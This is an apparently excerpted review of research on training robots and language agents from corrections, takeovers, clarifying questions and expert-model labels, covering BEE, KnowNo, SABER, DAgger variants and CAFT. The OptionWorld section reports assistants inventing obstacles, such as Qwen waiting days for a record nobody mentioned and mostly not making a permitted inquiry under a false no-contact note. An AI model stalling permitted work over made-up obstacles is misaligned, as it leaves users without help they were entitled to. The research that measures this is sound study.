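The second and third actions each depart from the average person by 0.4, but only the second is within the limit. BEE would choose it over copying. The third has the highest score, but it departs from the part of the correction on which people agree, and a critic trained on little data can easily overrate such an action. A rule with a single variance for both dimensions would accept both departures or reject both.

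During training, the algorithm enforces the limit through a penalty for ρ that grows in states where the policy keeps exceeding ε and shrinks elsewhere, so some violations remain. Once deployed, the robot no longer needs the correction model or the critic.

Zhao and colleagues gave BEE 90 runs on each of three real tasks, including about 20 corrections collected in advance. Success rose from 90.0% to 100% for the charger, from 0% to 85.0% for hanging a bag of snacks, and from 36.7% to 90.0% for aligning a cloth. Across these tasks and a fourth in simulation, BEE averaged 91.2%, while RLT, a reinforcement-learning method that uses corrections without modelling their spread, averaged 57.5% with the same number of runs. When the team trained the policy directly on the raw corrections instead of using the correction model, success at hanging snacks fell sharply. Results on that task were also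 much worse when a single limit for each state replaced the separate variances, but success with the charger did not change, as there was little room for improvement.

BEE's central assumption is that consistent corrections are good. If every operator overshoots in the same direction because of a quirk in the controller, their corrections vary little, so BEE holds the robot close to the error.

Variation can also produce a bad limit when there are two good solutions, as with the drone that could pass a tree on either side. Suppose half of the operators turn the wrist by 1.0 and half by −0.2. The average is still 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.6, but the limit allows only turns between about −0.06 and 0.86, which excludes what every operator did. The problem is less severe if the state or the VLA's proposal indicates which solution a person would choose. With more dimensions, one of them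 can also depart further before the average across dimensions exceeds the limit. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted variance is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

Airline supervisors might similarly agree that the agent must look up the booking but word the apology differently. BEE's formula requires numerical actions, so it would not apply directly. A developer could still compare several supervisors' corrections and enforce only the parts they share.

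### How good the takeovers are

Whether it is better to copy takeovers or use them as evidence depends on how good they are. If the operator's action is about the best available, copying it is the quickest way to learn it, and a badly trained critic can only interfere. But copying limits a robot that could learn to do better than the operator. A proper test would give both methods the same takeovers, which few experiments do.

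| Copying method | Alternative | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | ROVE | Same runs and takeovers | HG-DAgger fell below the starting policy on both tasks |
| Copying only high-advantage segments | ROVE | Same takeovers and same critic | ROVE had the higher average success rate |
| DAgger | BEE | Separate takeovers, equal number of runs | 63.3% against 100%, from a starting policy at 90.0% |
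| Imitation learning | HIL-SERL | Same number of human episodes | HIL-SERL had about twice the success rate |

*ROVE* has the closest comparison. HG-DAgger trained on the same takeovers and learned to hesitate, as the operators had. It copied everything, including the adaptation stage, so just cutting out that stage might have helped. The second row tests copying more strictly, because ROVE's critic had already removed the poor segments. ROVE still did better, which suggests that bad actions are worth keeping as negative examples. ROVE also outperformed a version of RECAP that was trained on the same robot data and treated everything after the adaptation stage as good. The two systems also trained their critics differently, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

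Comparisons made while the robots are learning are harder to interpret, because the operator corrects a different policy for each method and so the takeovers differ too. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, tested its own method against HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and another reinforcement-learning method on five real tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. The methods being compared may also start from different points. HIL-SERL never succeeded on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, because it had to learn its policy from scratch in a few dozen runs, while BEE began with a trained VLA. That result is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods use takeovers.

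Copying human takeovers with HG-DAgger improved Hu and colleagues' two-armed robot but made XPENG's humanoid worse. The two-armed robot's operator did not have to match its pose before taking over, because when she pressed a button, the arms followed her hand movements from their current position. This fits the idea that copying works when takeovers are smooth, although the tasks and models also differed between the two robots.

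The charger result complicates that explanation, because that robot had two ordinary arms and DAgger still made it worse. Its starting policy was already at 90%, and the insertion required millimetre accuracy. A takeover that rescues a struggling robot may be less precise than a good policy's own actions, so copying takeovers may become riskier as the robot improves. To test this, researchers would have to collect takeovers from skilled and unskilled operators on the same robot, starting from both weak and strong policies, and train both kinds of method on each set.

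## The case for finding out what the user wants

Corrections, demonstrations and takeovers all depend on the expert knowing what the agent was supposed to achieve. The goal is obvious when a robot is plugging in a charger, but it is harder to tell what a customer wants. Suppose a passenger whose ticket allows both changes and refunds writes, "I can't make Thursday's flight. Please sort it out." The agent reads the booking, applies the rules correctly, cancels the flight and refunds her, but she wanted to fly on Friday instead.

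Canceling and rebooking were both reasonable given what the agent knew, so an annotator cannot fix this run by replacing "cancel" with "rebook". The agent clearly should have asked the user which she wanted. Some researchers think many failures are like this one, where the agent competently acts on a wrong reading of the request.

### How much failure comes from missing information

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tests this view by withholding information from an agent and then letting it ask. It uses the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a real bug and succeeds if its code passes the project's tests. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten each bug report, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report and answered the agent's questions. Asking raised success rates by up to 74% over working from the short report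 alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, but Llama 3.1 70B, which asked vague questions, reached only 54% of its own. The researchers had to require the agents to ask, because they almost never did without encouragement.

A newer study, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests stronger models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further contact. It succeeds only if the software passes every test.

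| Model | No contact | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 tasks without contact with the user but only 25 when given complete requirements, so most of its failures came from missing information rather than lack of skill. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose jobs whose first request was incomplete. Some of the missing details were conventions that the tests relied on, such as how to start the program, which even a skilled agent could not have worked out.

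In a separate run after the conversation, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents got it wrong 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 67% of the tasks after asking its questions.

### What an intent annotation contains

To annotate the passenger's request, a supervisor could work through it like this:

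1. List the plausible readings. The passenger wants either a later flight or her money back.
2. Mark whatever in the history decides between them. If she asked about Friday's fares a moment earlier, that message supports the first reading. If nothing decides, record that too.
3. Label the next step as "act", "ask" or "hand back control". The agent should act if the history settles the matter and ask if the passenger can settle it. It should hand back control if the decision isn't its to make, as Xiaomi's phone agent does at a payment check.
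4. If the label is "ask", write the question and the action that should follow each answer.

The supervisor has to distinguish what the passenger wanted from what the agent could have known. An annotator who has seen the passenger's hidden instructions, as Zeng and colleagues' annotating model had, knows that she wants to fly on Friday and may label "rebook" as the right action. An agent trained on that label learns to guess what passengers want.

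Later messages are good evidence of intent because people often explain what they meant once work is under way. For the Upwork tasks, GPT-6 Astra generated 512 questions about the requirements, with reference answers, from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. Li and colleagues found that when clients added requirements after the first request, on average 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation.

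### When the intent label is wrong

A wrong intent label can make a correct action look like a mistake. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench and found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file. The benchmark accepts only one, so an agent that charges the other scores 0 even though it did what she asked. In another task, the customer wanted to use the gift card with the smallest balance first, but the reference answer charged a different card.

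Cuadron and colleagues corrected the reference answers and completed the instructions. GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks then rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, with no change to the agent. The effect of wrong intent labels alone is unknown, because the researchers made both repairs at once and some of the reference answers were wrong because they broke the airline's rules, not because someone had misread what the customer wanted.

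The annotator should accept every outcome that satisfies the request. The revised benchmark does this for some tasks. For example, it accepts a new booking with either no bags or three free ones.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on the wrong reading is greater than the cost of the question. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay. If the answer will settle the matter, the agent should ask when

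(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the passenger wants a later flight and a 0.3 probability that they want a refund. A wrong choice loses 10 points, and asking a question loses 1. Rebooking without asking loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, which is 2 more than asking. The agent should stop asking once it is more than 90% sure.

But if she gives a useful answer only one time in five, a question saves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which is less than it costs.

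Some wrong choices may also do more harm than others. Suppose a wrong cancellation causes a loss of 10, because someone else may take her seat, while a wrong rebooking causes a loss of only 2, because she can still cancel. Rebooking then loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, so the agent should rebook without asking. A supervisor knows which actions the airline can reverse, so she can help by estimating these losses. The agent still needs a trustworthy estimate of *p*, and language models are often confident when they are wrong.

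### KnowNo: deciding when a robot needs help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability.

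1. Collect *N* example scenarios of the kind the robot will meet. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. In each scenario, have a language model propose four next steps, A to D, and add E, "an option not listed here".
3. Have a person mark the option that matches the user's true intent.
4. Record the probability *f* that the model gives to that option, and let the scenario's score be 1 − *f*. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
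5. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let *q* be the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
6. In a new scenario, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. When two readings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both remain, so the robot asks. When the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, only the first reading remains, so it acts.

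The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The right option is in the set if the score falls within the first 341 places, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or about 85%. Ren and colleagues set ε slightly lower, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the one set of examples they have. For a task with several steps, the score comes from the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability.

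A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often but does not break the guarantee. With PaLM-2L, a kitchen robot needed help in 67% of cases. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. It still met the 85% target in tests of planning alone, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort food according to preferences that the instructions only partly revealed. They aimed for 75% success and got 74%, compared with 38% without help. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

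Labeling is quick because marking the intended option doesn't require finding a mistake in a long run. A person labeled 400 single-step scenarios in about an hour and a half, or roughly 14 seconds each.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. KnowNo also applies the same threshold to all failures, from a misplaced block to a metal bowl in a microwave, although the cost rule would require much more certainty about the bowl. Developers could calibrate dangerous steps separately, with a lower ε.

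### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead train the model to ask. They suspect that chatbots seldom do so because annotators usually compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question even when it assumes too much. Their method compares replies by where they lead:

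1. Take a query to which several people have given different answers, for example because they understood it differently.
2. Have the model propose several clarifying questions, and one direct answer.
3. For each person, have a simulated user who knows the answer that person expects reply to each clarifying question. The model then gives its final answer.
4. Score each clarifying question by the share of people who end up with the answer they expected. Score the direct answer by the share for whom it is right.
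5. Prefer the reply with the higher score. In a tie between a question and a direct answer, prefer the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.
6. Train on the resulting pairs with DPO, the preference method that Qin and colleagues used for computer-use agents.

Suppose ten people ask who won the football championship, and seven mean soccer while three mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies seven. Asking which sport they mean satisfies all ten if the model knows both winners. If it knows only the soccer champion, asking also satisfies seven, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. Whether the label should be to ask or to answer therefore depends on what the model can do with the reply, which an annotator who sees only the user's question can't judge. AggreVaTe similarly scores an action by how well the rest of the run goes.

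The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well its answers matched the ones people expected. A version of Llama 3 8B trained this way, which always asked a question first, scored 36.5, compared with 30.9 for a version trained on ordinary preference judgements and 24.8 for one that answered directly. Part of the gain may come from hints, because the simulated user sees the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. Scores rose from 31.2 to 42.9 even on queries with only one reading.

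Models learned what to ask better than they learned when to ask. A version of Llama 3 that could choose between asking and answering scored only 29.1. The Llama 2 version's choices matched people's judgement of whether a query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. This test is harsh because the training rewards asking only when the question helps, but the models still have a lot of room for improvement.

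### Saving questions for steps that change something

A wrong lookup does little harm, so the cost rule favours asking before steps such as cancellations and refunds. These make up only 14% to 18% of the steps in τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of database changes in each run with the number in a successful reference run. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing change went with an 87% to 96% drop in the odds of success, depending on the model. For steps that only gather information, the drop was 4% to 19%. The scoring exaggerates this contrast because τ-bench checks the final state of the database, and an extra cancellation nearly always makes that state wrong. Still, a real airline would also care far more about a wrong cancellation than an unnecessary lookup.

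The SABER safeguard has a second model restate each proposed database change in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the rules before these changes and trims less relevant parts of the conversation from the agent's input. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmations and trimming, and to 78.7% when rule reminders were added. On retail tasks, confirmations and trimming raised it from 66.9% to 80.5%, but adding reminders lowered it to 77.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks with SABER than without it.

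When an agent asks a user to confirm an action, it presents only one reading of what the user wants. A passenger who reads "I will cancel Thursday's flight and refund you" may agree without realising that she could have moved to a Friday flight. When two readings are still plausible, the agent should offer both. Confirmation also does not prevent the agent from breaking rules. The customer with the basic economy ticket could approve her cancellation even though the airline's rules did not allow it.

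### Asking in time

Asking the user a question helps only if the answer comes in time to act on it. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in simulations of 60 days each. The assistants had to notice problems in a stream of events and records and deal with them before a deadline. The best system resolved 61.6% of the problems and the worst 23.6%.

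In one run, Gemini noticed that a food business had an inspection and a pickup at overlapping times. It tried to ask about this on Day 10, but the contact was unavailable. The people it needed were available by Day 15, a week before the Day 22 deadline, but it never followed up. The researchers then restarted the run from a saved point with a reminder to follow up on unfinished work. In one of three attempts, Gemini asked on Day 22 and carried out the agreed solution on Day 27. At that pace, it would have had to ask by Day 17 to meet the deadline.

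Assistants also invented reasons not to ask. After an office rejected a request for a rent review, Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to wait for it. The rejection had not mentioned a record, but Qwen was still waiting five days later. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a Qwen model a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone, and it made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials. When the note correctly distinguished asking from making a commitment, the model inquired in all 60. It never contacted anyone in the control trials, where contact was forbidden.

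For annotators, this means that the useful state to label is often the first one where the assistant could have asked, or where a contact became available again, rather than the last one before the deadline. If a false note caused the delay, the annotator should correct both the note and the failure to ask.

### Separating required fixes from preferences

Users also reveal what they want when they complain about a result, but a single message can mix several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate comments and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. Let *V* be the set of all responses that fully satisfy the request, and *V*ᴄ the subset that also satisfies a given comment.

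- If *V*ᴄ = *V*, every good response already satisfies the comment, so it is a required fix.
- If *V*ᴄ is smaller than *V* but not empty, a response can be fully correct without satisfying the comment, so it is a preference.
- If the comment is unclear, contradicts the request or asks for something else, it provides nothing to learn for that request.

Suppose the passenger named her departure airport and the agent booked a flight from another one. Correcting the airport is a required fix. "I'd rather have an aisle seat" is a preference, and a request for a hotel recommendation is a new task. An agent that learned from all three in the same way might start booking aisle seats for everyone.

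The SLIFT system trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The first learns the required fixes as default behaviour. The second reads the request and the first one's response, then decides whether to leave the response alone or suggest a refinement. Using the first add-on to learn both fixes and preferences lowered the average score on a test of learning from feedback from 53.2 to 51.1. Leaving out examples in which the response needed no refinement lowered accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions from 69.7% to 57.6%.

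These experiments used chat responses rather than agents' actions, and the model sorted the comments itself, without human experts. Simulated users also warrant caution, because another model judged 97.0% of their feedback to be relevant, specific and usable, but only 50.4% of real users' feedback.

### Whether agents that ask become tiresome

One objection is that agents trained to ask will pester people with needless questions, but results vary greatly by model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mixture of complete and shortened bug reports and strongly encouraged them to ask when necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on only 3% of the complete reports and failed to ask on 18% of the shortened ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked on 93% of the complete reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models are now old, but the results show that more encouragement to ask doesn't reliably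 lead to better judgement.

More recent agents often ask too little. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, used programming tasks for which the benchmark lists the questions an agent ought to ask. With a simple prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were on the list, but it asked only 15% of the listed questions. Their own method, CONTRA, raised the second figure to 37% and lowered the first to 50%. It tests each possible question before asking it:

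1. Discard the question if it is irrelevant or the request already answers it.
2. Write down two plausible answers and generate three programs for each.
3. Run all six programs on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. Keep the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs for the first answer agree on one output and two or more for the second agree on a different one.

Asking the user a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. An airline could test a question by running its agent in a simulator with each possible answer and comparing the final bookings. The bookings would usually be the same whether the trip was for business or pleasure, so the agent would usually have no reason to ask about that.

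Fang and colleagues also found that, when all three systems used the same language model, the coding agent OpenHands asked at least one needless question on 32.5% of tasks that were already fully specified, while Claude Code and CONTRA each did so on 5%. But better questions led to only slightly better programs. GPT-5.5's success rate was 62.5% with the simple prompt and 64.6% with CONTRA.

Training can reduce the number of questions without reducing success. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent, rewarding questions that were new, specific to the bug report, answerable by the user, and likely to help. The agent fixed 36.8% of bugs after an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 35.6% after 5.1 questions from GPT-5. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, close to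 the 22.4% the agent achieved with no questions at all, so questions that users can't answer take up their time and barely help the agent.

Even the trained model asked many such questions. On average, only about 37% of its questions asked for information in the full bug report, though a real user might know more than the report says. All these experiments used simulated users, who never lose patience, so the experiments don't measure *c*, the downside of asking a question. An airline could estimate it by having its agent ask an extra question in a random sample of conversations and recording how many more customers give up.

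## The case for a stronger model in the expert's place

DAgger calls for an expert in every state the agent reaches, including the dull ones, and few experts can spare the time. When Li and colleagues applied DAgger to software repair, they collected five rounds of 512 runs each. If an average run lasted 30 turns, that makes about 77,000 labels. A programmer who took a minute over each would need 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. The expert in their experiment was a language model, which can read a long history in seconds. (Machines have played this part before. The expert in DAgger's Super Mario Bros. experiment was a planning program.)

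Model labels are also cheap. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a large model for the next action in about 3,000 states that a small question-answering agent had reached. Running the agent, paying for the labels and retraining cost the equivalent of about $7. The person who labeled robot scenarios for KnowNo spent 14 seconds on each. At that pace, 3,000 labels would take almost 12 hours. Labeling the question-answering agent's states would take a person even longer, because reading search results is slower than picking one of five options.

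### Taking over at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues call their software-repair takeovers *on-policy expert corrections*. The procedure has six steps.

1. Pick a turn at random from the first 30.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the format the expert model is used to, and let the expert finish the job. Nothing tells the expert that another model did the earlier work.
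4. Run the project's tests and keep only the runs that pass.
5. Discard any run in which the agent took an identical action three times in a row, or called a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row.
6. Train the student on the expert's turns only. The student's own turns stay in the history but do not count towards the loss, which is called *masking*.

The researchers trained students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller student's expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model, and the larger one's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller student fixed 14% more bugs with takeovers than with ordinary cloning, and the larger fixed 13% more. The larger student fixed 39.0% of the bugs after training on a mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations, 4.6 percentage points (23 bugs) more than after training on 2,000 demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations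 in the mixture, it fixed 40.0%. In early tests the mixture did better than either kind of data alone, much as Li and Zhang found on simulated robots.

Masking and the repetition filter mattered as much as the takeovers. Without masking, the larger student fixed 31.8% of the bugs, barely more than the 31.2% it fixed before this training, so learning to imitate its own turns cancelled the benefit of learning from the expert's. Masking made no difference to the smaller student. Without the filter, the larger student fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, another selection of bugs from the same benchmark, the smaller student fell from 17% to 11%, lower than the 13.3% it scored before training. The filter removed only about 8% of the smaller student's runs and 4% of the larger one's. All the removed runs had passed the tests, because some bugs are so easy that an agent stuck in a loop still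 fixes them.

The timing of the takeover mattered less. The researchers trained the larger student on three equal sets of runs that differed in when the expert took over. The student fixed 31.0% of the bugs when the expert had taken over in the first six turns and 32.6% when the expert had waited until turn 16 or later. The difference is only eight bugs out of 500, but it is in the expected direction. If it helps to correct the agent in states it reached itself, later takeovers should work better, because the student wrote almost all of the history they start from.

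### How long the expert should stay

In Lauffer and colleagues' work, the expert always finished the task. Ye and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They measured expert use by counting everything the expert model produced, including runs that a filter later discarded.

On command-line programming tasks, students trained on three expert turns per takeover scored 7.8 points higher than students trained on one, and the extra turns cost 11% more. Letting the expert continue to the end cost more still, with no clear further gain. Extra turns are cheap because the expert has to read the whole history before its first action anyway, and providers then charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has just processed. Late turns may also be poor examples. On the question-answering tasks, dropping everything after the expert's third turn raised accuracy slightly in runs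 where the student had originally failed. Ye and colleagues suspect that a long continuation often comes from an expert that was struggling too. Xiaomi's teacher model also hands control back to the phone agent after a limited number of steps.

The same experiments provide the equal-cost comparison between corrections and demonstrations that is missing for human experts. Short takeovers beat the best cloned student at 20% lower cost on question answering and 83% lower cost on the command-line tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the expert had to play to the end to match the best cloned student, and the saving was only 5%. These savings assume an expert that is billed by the token and can easily take over partway through another agent's work.

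### A label at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same developer.

As in the original, the expert acts with probability β at each turn and the student acts the rest of the time, but the expert's choice is the label in every state. β is 1 in the first of the five rounds, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. After each round, the researchers dropped the runs that ended without a valid code change and trained the student on the labels from the rest.

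In a variant modelled on AggreVaTe, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns, then the expert completes the run. The expert again labels every state. The researchers compared both versions with cloning, reinforcement learning, and *on-policy distillation*, in which the student takes every action and training moves its token probabilities towards the expert's. Distillation requires the expert's token probabilities, which people and most commercial models cannot provide.

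| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Expert demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and expert alternate by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The figures are success rates on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both students are small models that perform far below the leading models of late 2026, so only the differences between the methods matter. With the smaller student, alternating by turn solved 18 more tasks than distillation did, and with the larger it solved 17 more.

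Two of the baselines had less training data. Reinforcement learning used 293 tasks, while the other methods could use 2,338, so its poor result is weak evidence about the method. The cloned students trained on 684 successful demonstrations, whereas DAgger collected new runs every round. When Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples for the 4B student, DAgger still outperformed cloning. On a 100-task subset, DAgger reached 26% and cloning peaked at 20%.

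A more serious reservation is that the expert always controls at least 60% of the turns. At 60%, the chance that the student acts five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the expert acts competently within a turn or two of nearly every mistake the student makes. Once deployed, the student has to act alone for dozens of turns. DAgger's guarantee also requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero, which it does not do under this schedule.

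Still, the variant that let the student act alone for longer did worse. Li and colleagues argue that a weak student acting alone soon reaches states where it can learn little from any label. This may also explain why late takeovers did no harm in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, where the larger student could fix 31% of the bugs before the corrections began. How long the student should act alone probably depends on how good it already is.

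### Why the expert should write the whole action

Distillation lost to DAgger even though it trains on states the student reached. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) offers an explanation. It separates who produced the history from who began the current action, which the term "on-policy" usually runs together. In distillation the student does both, so the expert can only show how it would continue what the student has already started writing. If the airline agent has written the name of the cancellation tool, the expert can only supply the booking number.

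The researchers tried all four combinations with three models on four sets of tasks. Student histories with actions written entirely by the expert gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 cases. The success rate was lowest in all 12 when the student wrote both, although including a modest share of such data in a mixture helped. In states with an uncorrected error, the researchers also had the expert continue from half of the student's tool call. With one model, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80.2% to 56.2%.

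Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in ALFWorld. Short takeovers reached 77.2% in unfamiliar households, while distillation never passed 72.9%, even with about 15 times as much computing time.

### Judging actions instead of supplying them

A model may be better at recognising a good action than at choosing one. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, using agents cloned from existing demonstrations. GPT-4 either supplied the next action or read part of the agent's own run and listed the steps that had helped, with the same amount of output allowed for each. They then trained a small *language feedback model* to judge steps the same way, used it to pick out the agent's good actions, and trained the agent on those.

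In ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, the cloned agent completed 45.8% of tasks. Training on GPT-4's actions lowered that to 39.0%, and a DAgger version, in which GPT-4 labelled whole stretches of a run afterwards, lowered it to 22.5%. Training on the approved actions raised it slightly, to 47.1%. GPT-4's actions made the agent worse because GPT-4 was bad at the tasks. ScienceWorld offers about 1,900 plausible actions in an average state, and GPT-4, though the larger model, completed only 1.3% of the tasks on its own. Current models are far better, but developers should still check whether the expert can do the job before they train on its actions.

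Zeng and colleagues went further and had the expert explain what was wrong. Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning or CAFT, works on the student's own runs:

1. The student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. The expert, Gemma 4 31B, marks every step as correct or incorrect and says whether it matters to the outcome. Steps that don't matter drop out.
3. The student trains on the expert's critique and correction of each incorrect step, with the mistake still in the history, and on its own correct steps at a tenth of the weight.

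To find out which part of the annotation helps the student, the researchers kept the runs and annotations fixed and changed only what the student learned to write. The table gives the average success rate of four students, with one column for the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and one for WebShop, a simulated store.

| What the student learns from a mistake | τ²-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
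| No training | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action, mistake removed from the history | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Corrected action, mistake left in the history | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Critique only | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Students that learned only to explain their mistakes beat students that learned only to correct them in all eight comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. The full method beat ordinary action labels by 8.4 points on average. Much of that comes from Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, without which the average is 5.6.

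Zeng and colleagues leave open why critiques help so much. One plausible reason is that a critique applies to more situations than an action does. A lookup call contains one customer's booking number, but "I cancelled without checking the fare" is relevant to every cancellation the agent handles. The τ²-bench figures call for some caution because Gemma 4 31B also played the customers and helped to score the runs. The students may have learned partly to suit that model, though this should affect all the versions alike.

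The students' correct steps were worth keeping: Nemotron scored 7.1 points lower on τ²-bench when they were left out. CAFT keeps only the steps that the expert has approved, which may explain why its result differs from that of Lauffer and colleagues, whose larger student got worse when it trained on its own turns. Those turns included everything the student had done before the takeover, good or bad. A test at the end of a run can't show which steps were good, so a person or a model has to read them.

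### When copying the expert works better

The same expert's demonstrations made all three smaller students worse on WebShop, where the students often kept searching until they ran out of turns. On τ²-bench, the demonstrations worked better than critiques for two of the three.

| Student | Demonstrations | CAFT | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
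| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 56.0% |

Both successful students are Gemma models, like the expert, which might make its habits easier to copy. But their performance also collapsed on WebShop, so sharing a model family with the expert doesn't prevent failure. Mixing demonstrations and critiques worked best for the Gemma students, but worse than critiques alone for Nemotron. The expert's success rate doesn't predict whether its demonstrations will help, so a developer would have to try a small batch of each kind of data.

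Zeng and colleagues also used each kind of training as a starting point for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps, the agent that started with critiques scored about 5 points higher on held-out tasks than both the agent that started with demonstrations and the one that had neither kind of training. They tested this only on Nemotron, the student that already did better with critiques, so the result may not hold for the others.

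### How much of the expertise is in the answer key

CAFT's expert could see the answer key and the customer's hidden instructions, which a skilled colleague would not have. With that information, training raised the three smaller students 14.8 points above their starting level on τ²-bench. Without it, the gain was 7.5 points smaller, so about half of the gain depended on the expert knowing what each task required. The detailed instructions on how to judge a step mattered much less. Replacing them with a bare question reduced the gain by about 3 points when the expert had the answer key.

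Another of their tests suggests how valuable the answer key is. The expert watched the untrained students work and replaced each action it judged wrong. With these corrections, the students succeeded in 67% to 78% of attempts on τ²-bench, compared with 65% when the expert did the tasks itself. On WebShop they succeeded in 80% or 81%, compared with the expert's 53%. The expert presumably had the same hidden information while correcting the students as it had during annotation. If so, a weak agent advised by a model with the answer key did better than the stronger model working without the key.

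Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) had already used this effect in *Better than Your Teacher*. They point out that correcting a student can be harder than doing the task, because the expert first has to undo the student's mistakes. They therefore told the expert, GPT-4o, things the student could not see, such as where each object was in the ALFWorld households. GPT-4o alone completed 65.7% of the games in unfamiliar households, while a student with 8 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4o's corrections, completed 91.8%.

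However, the hidden information has to stay out of the labels. If the expert knows that the mug is in the third cabinet and labels "go to cabinet 3", the student learns to walk to a cabinet for no reason it can see. A useful correction has the student check the places where people usually keep mugs. When Choudhury and Sodhi let the expert use its information too freely, the student's success rate dropped to 5.2%. Any kind of annotator can make the same mistake, for example with the passenger who secretly wanted to fly on Friday.

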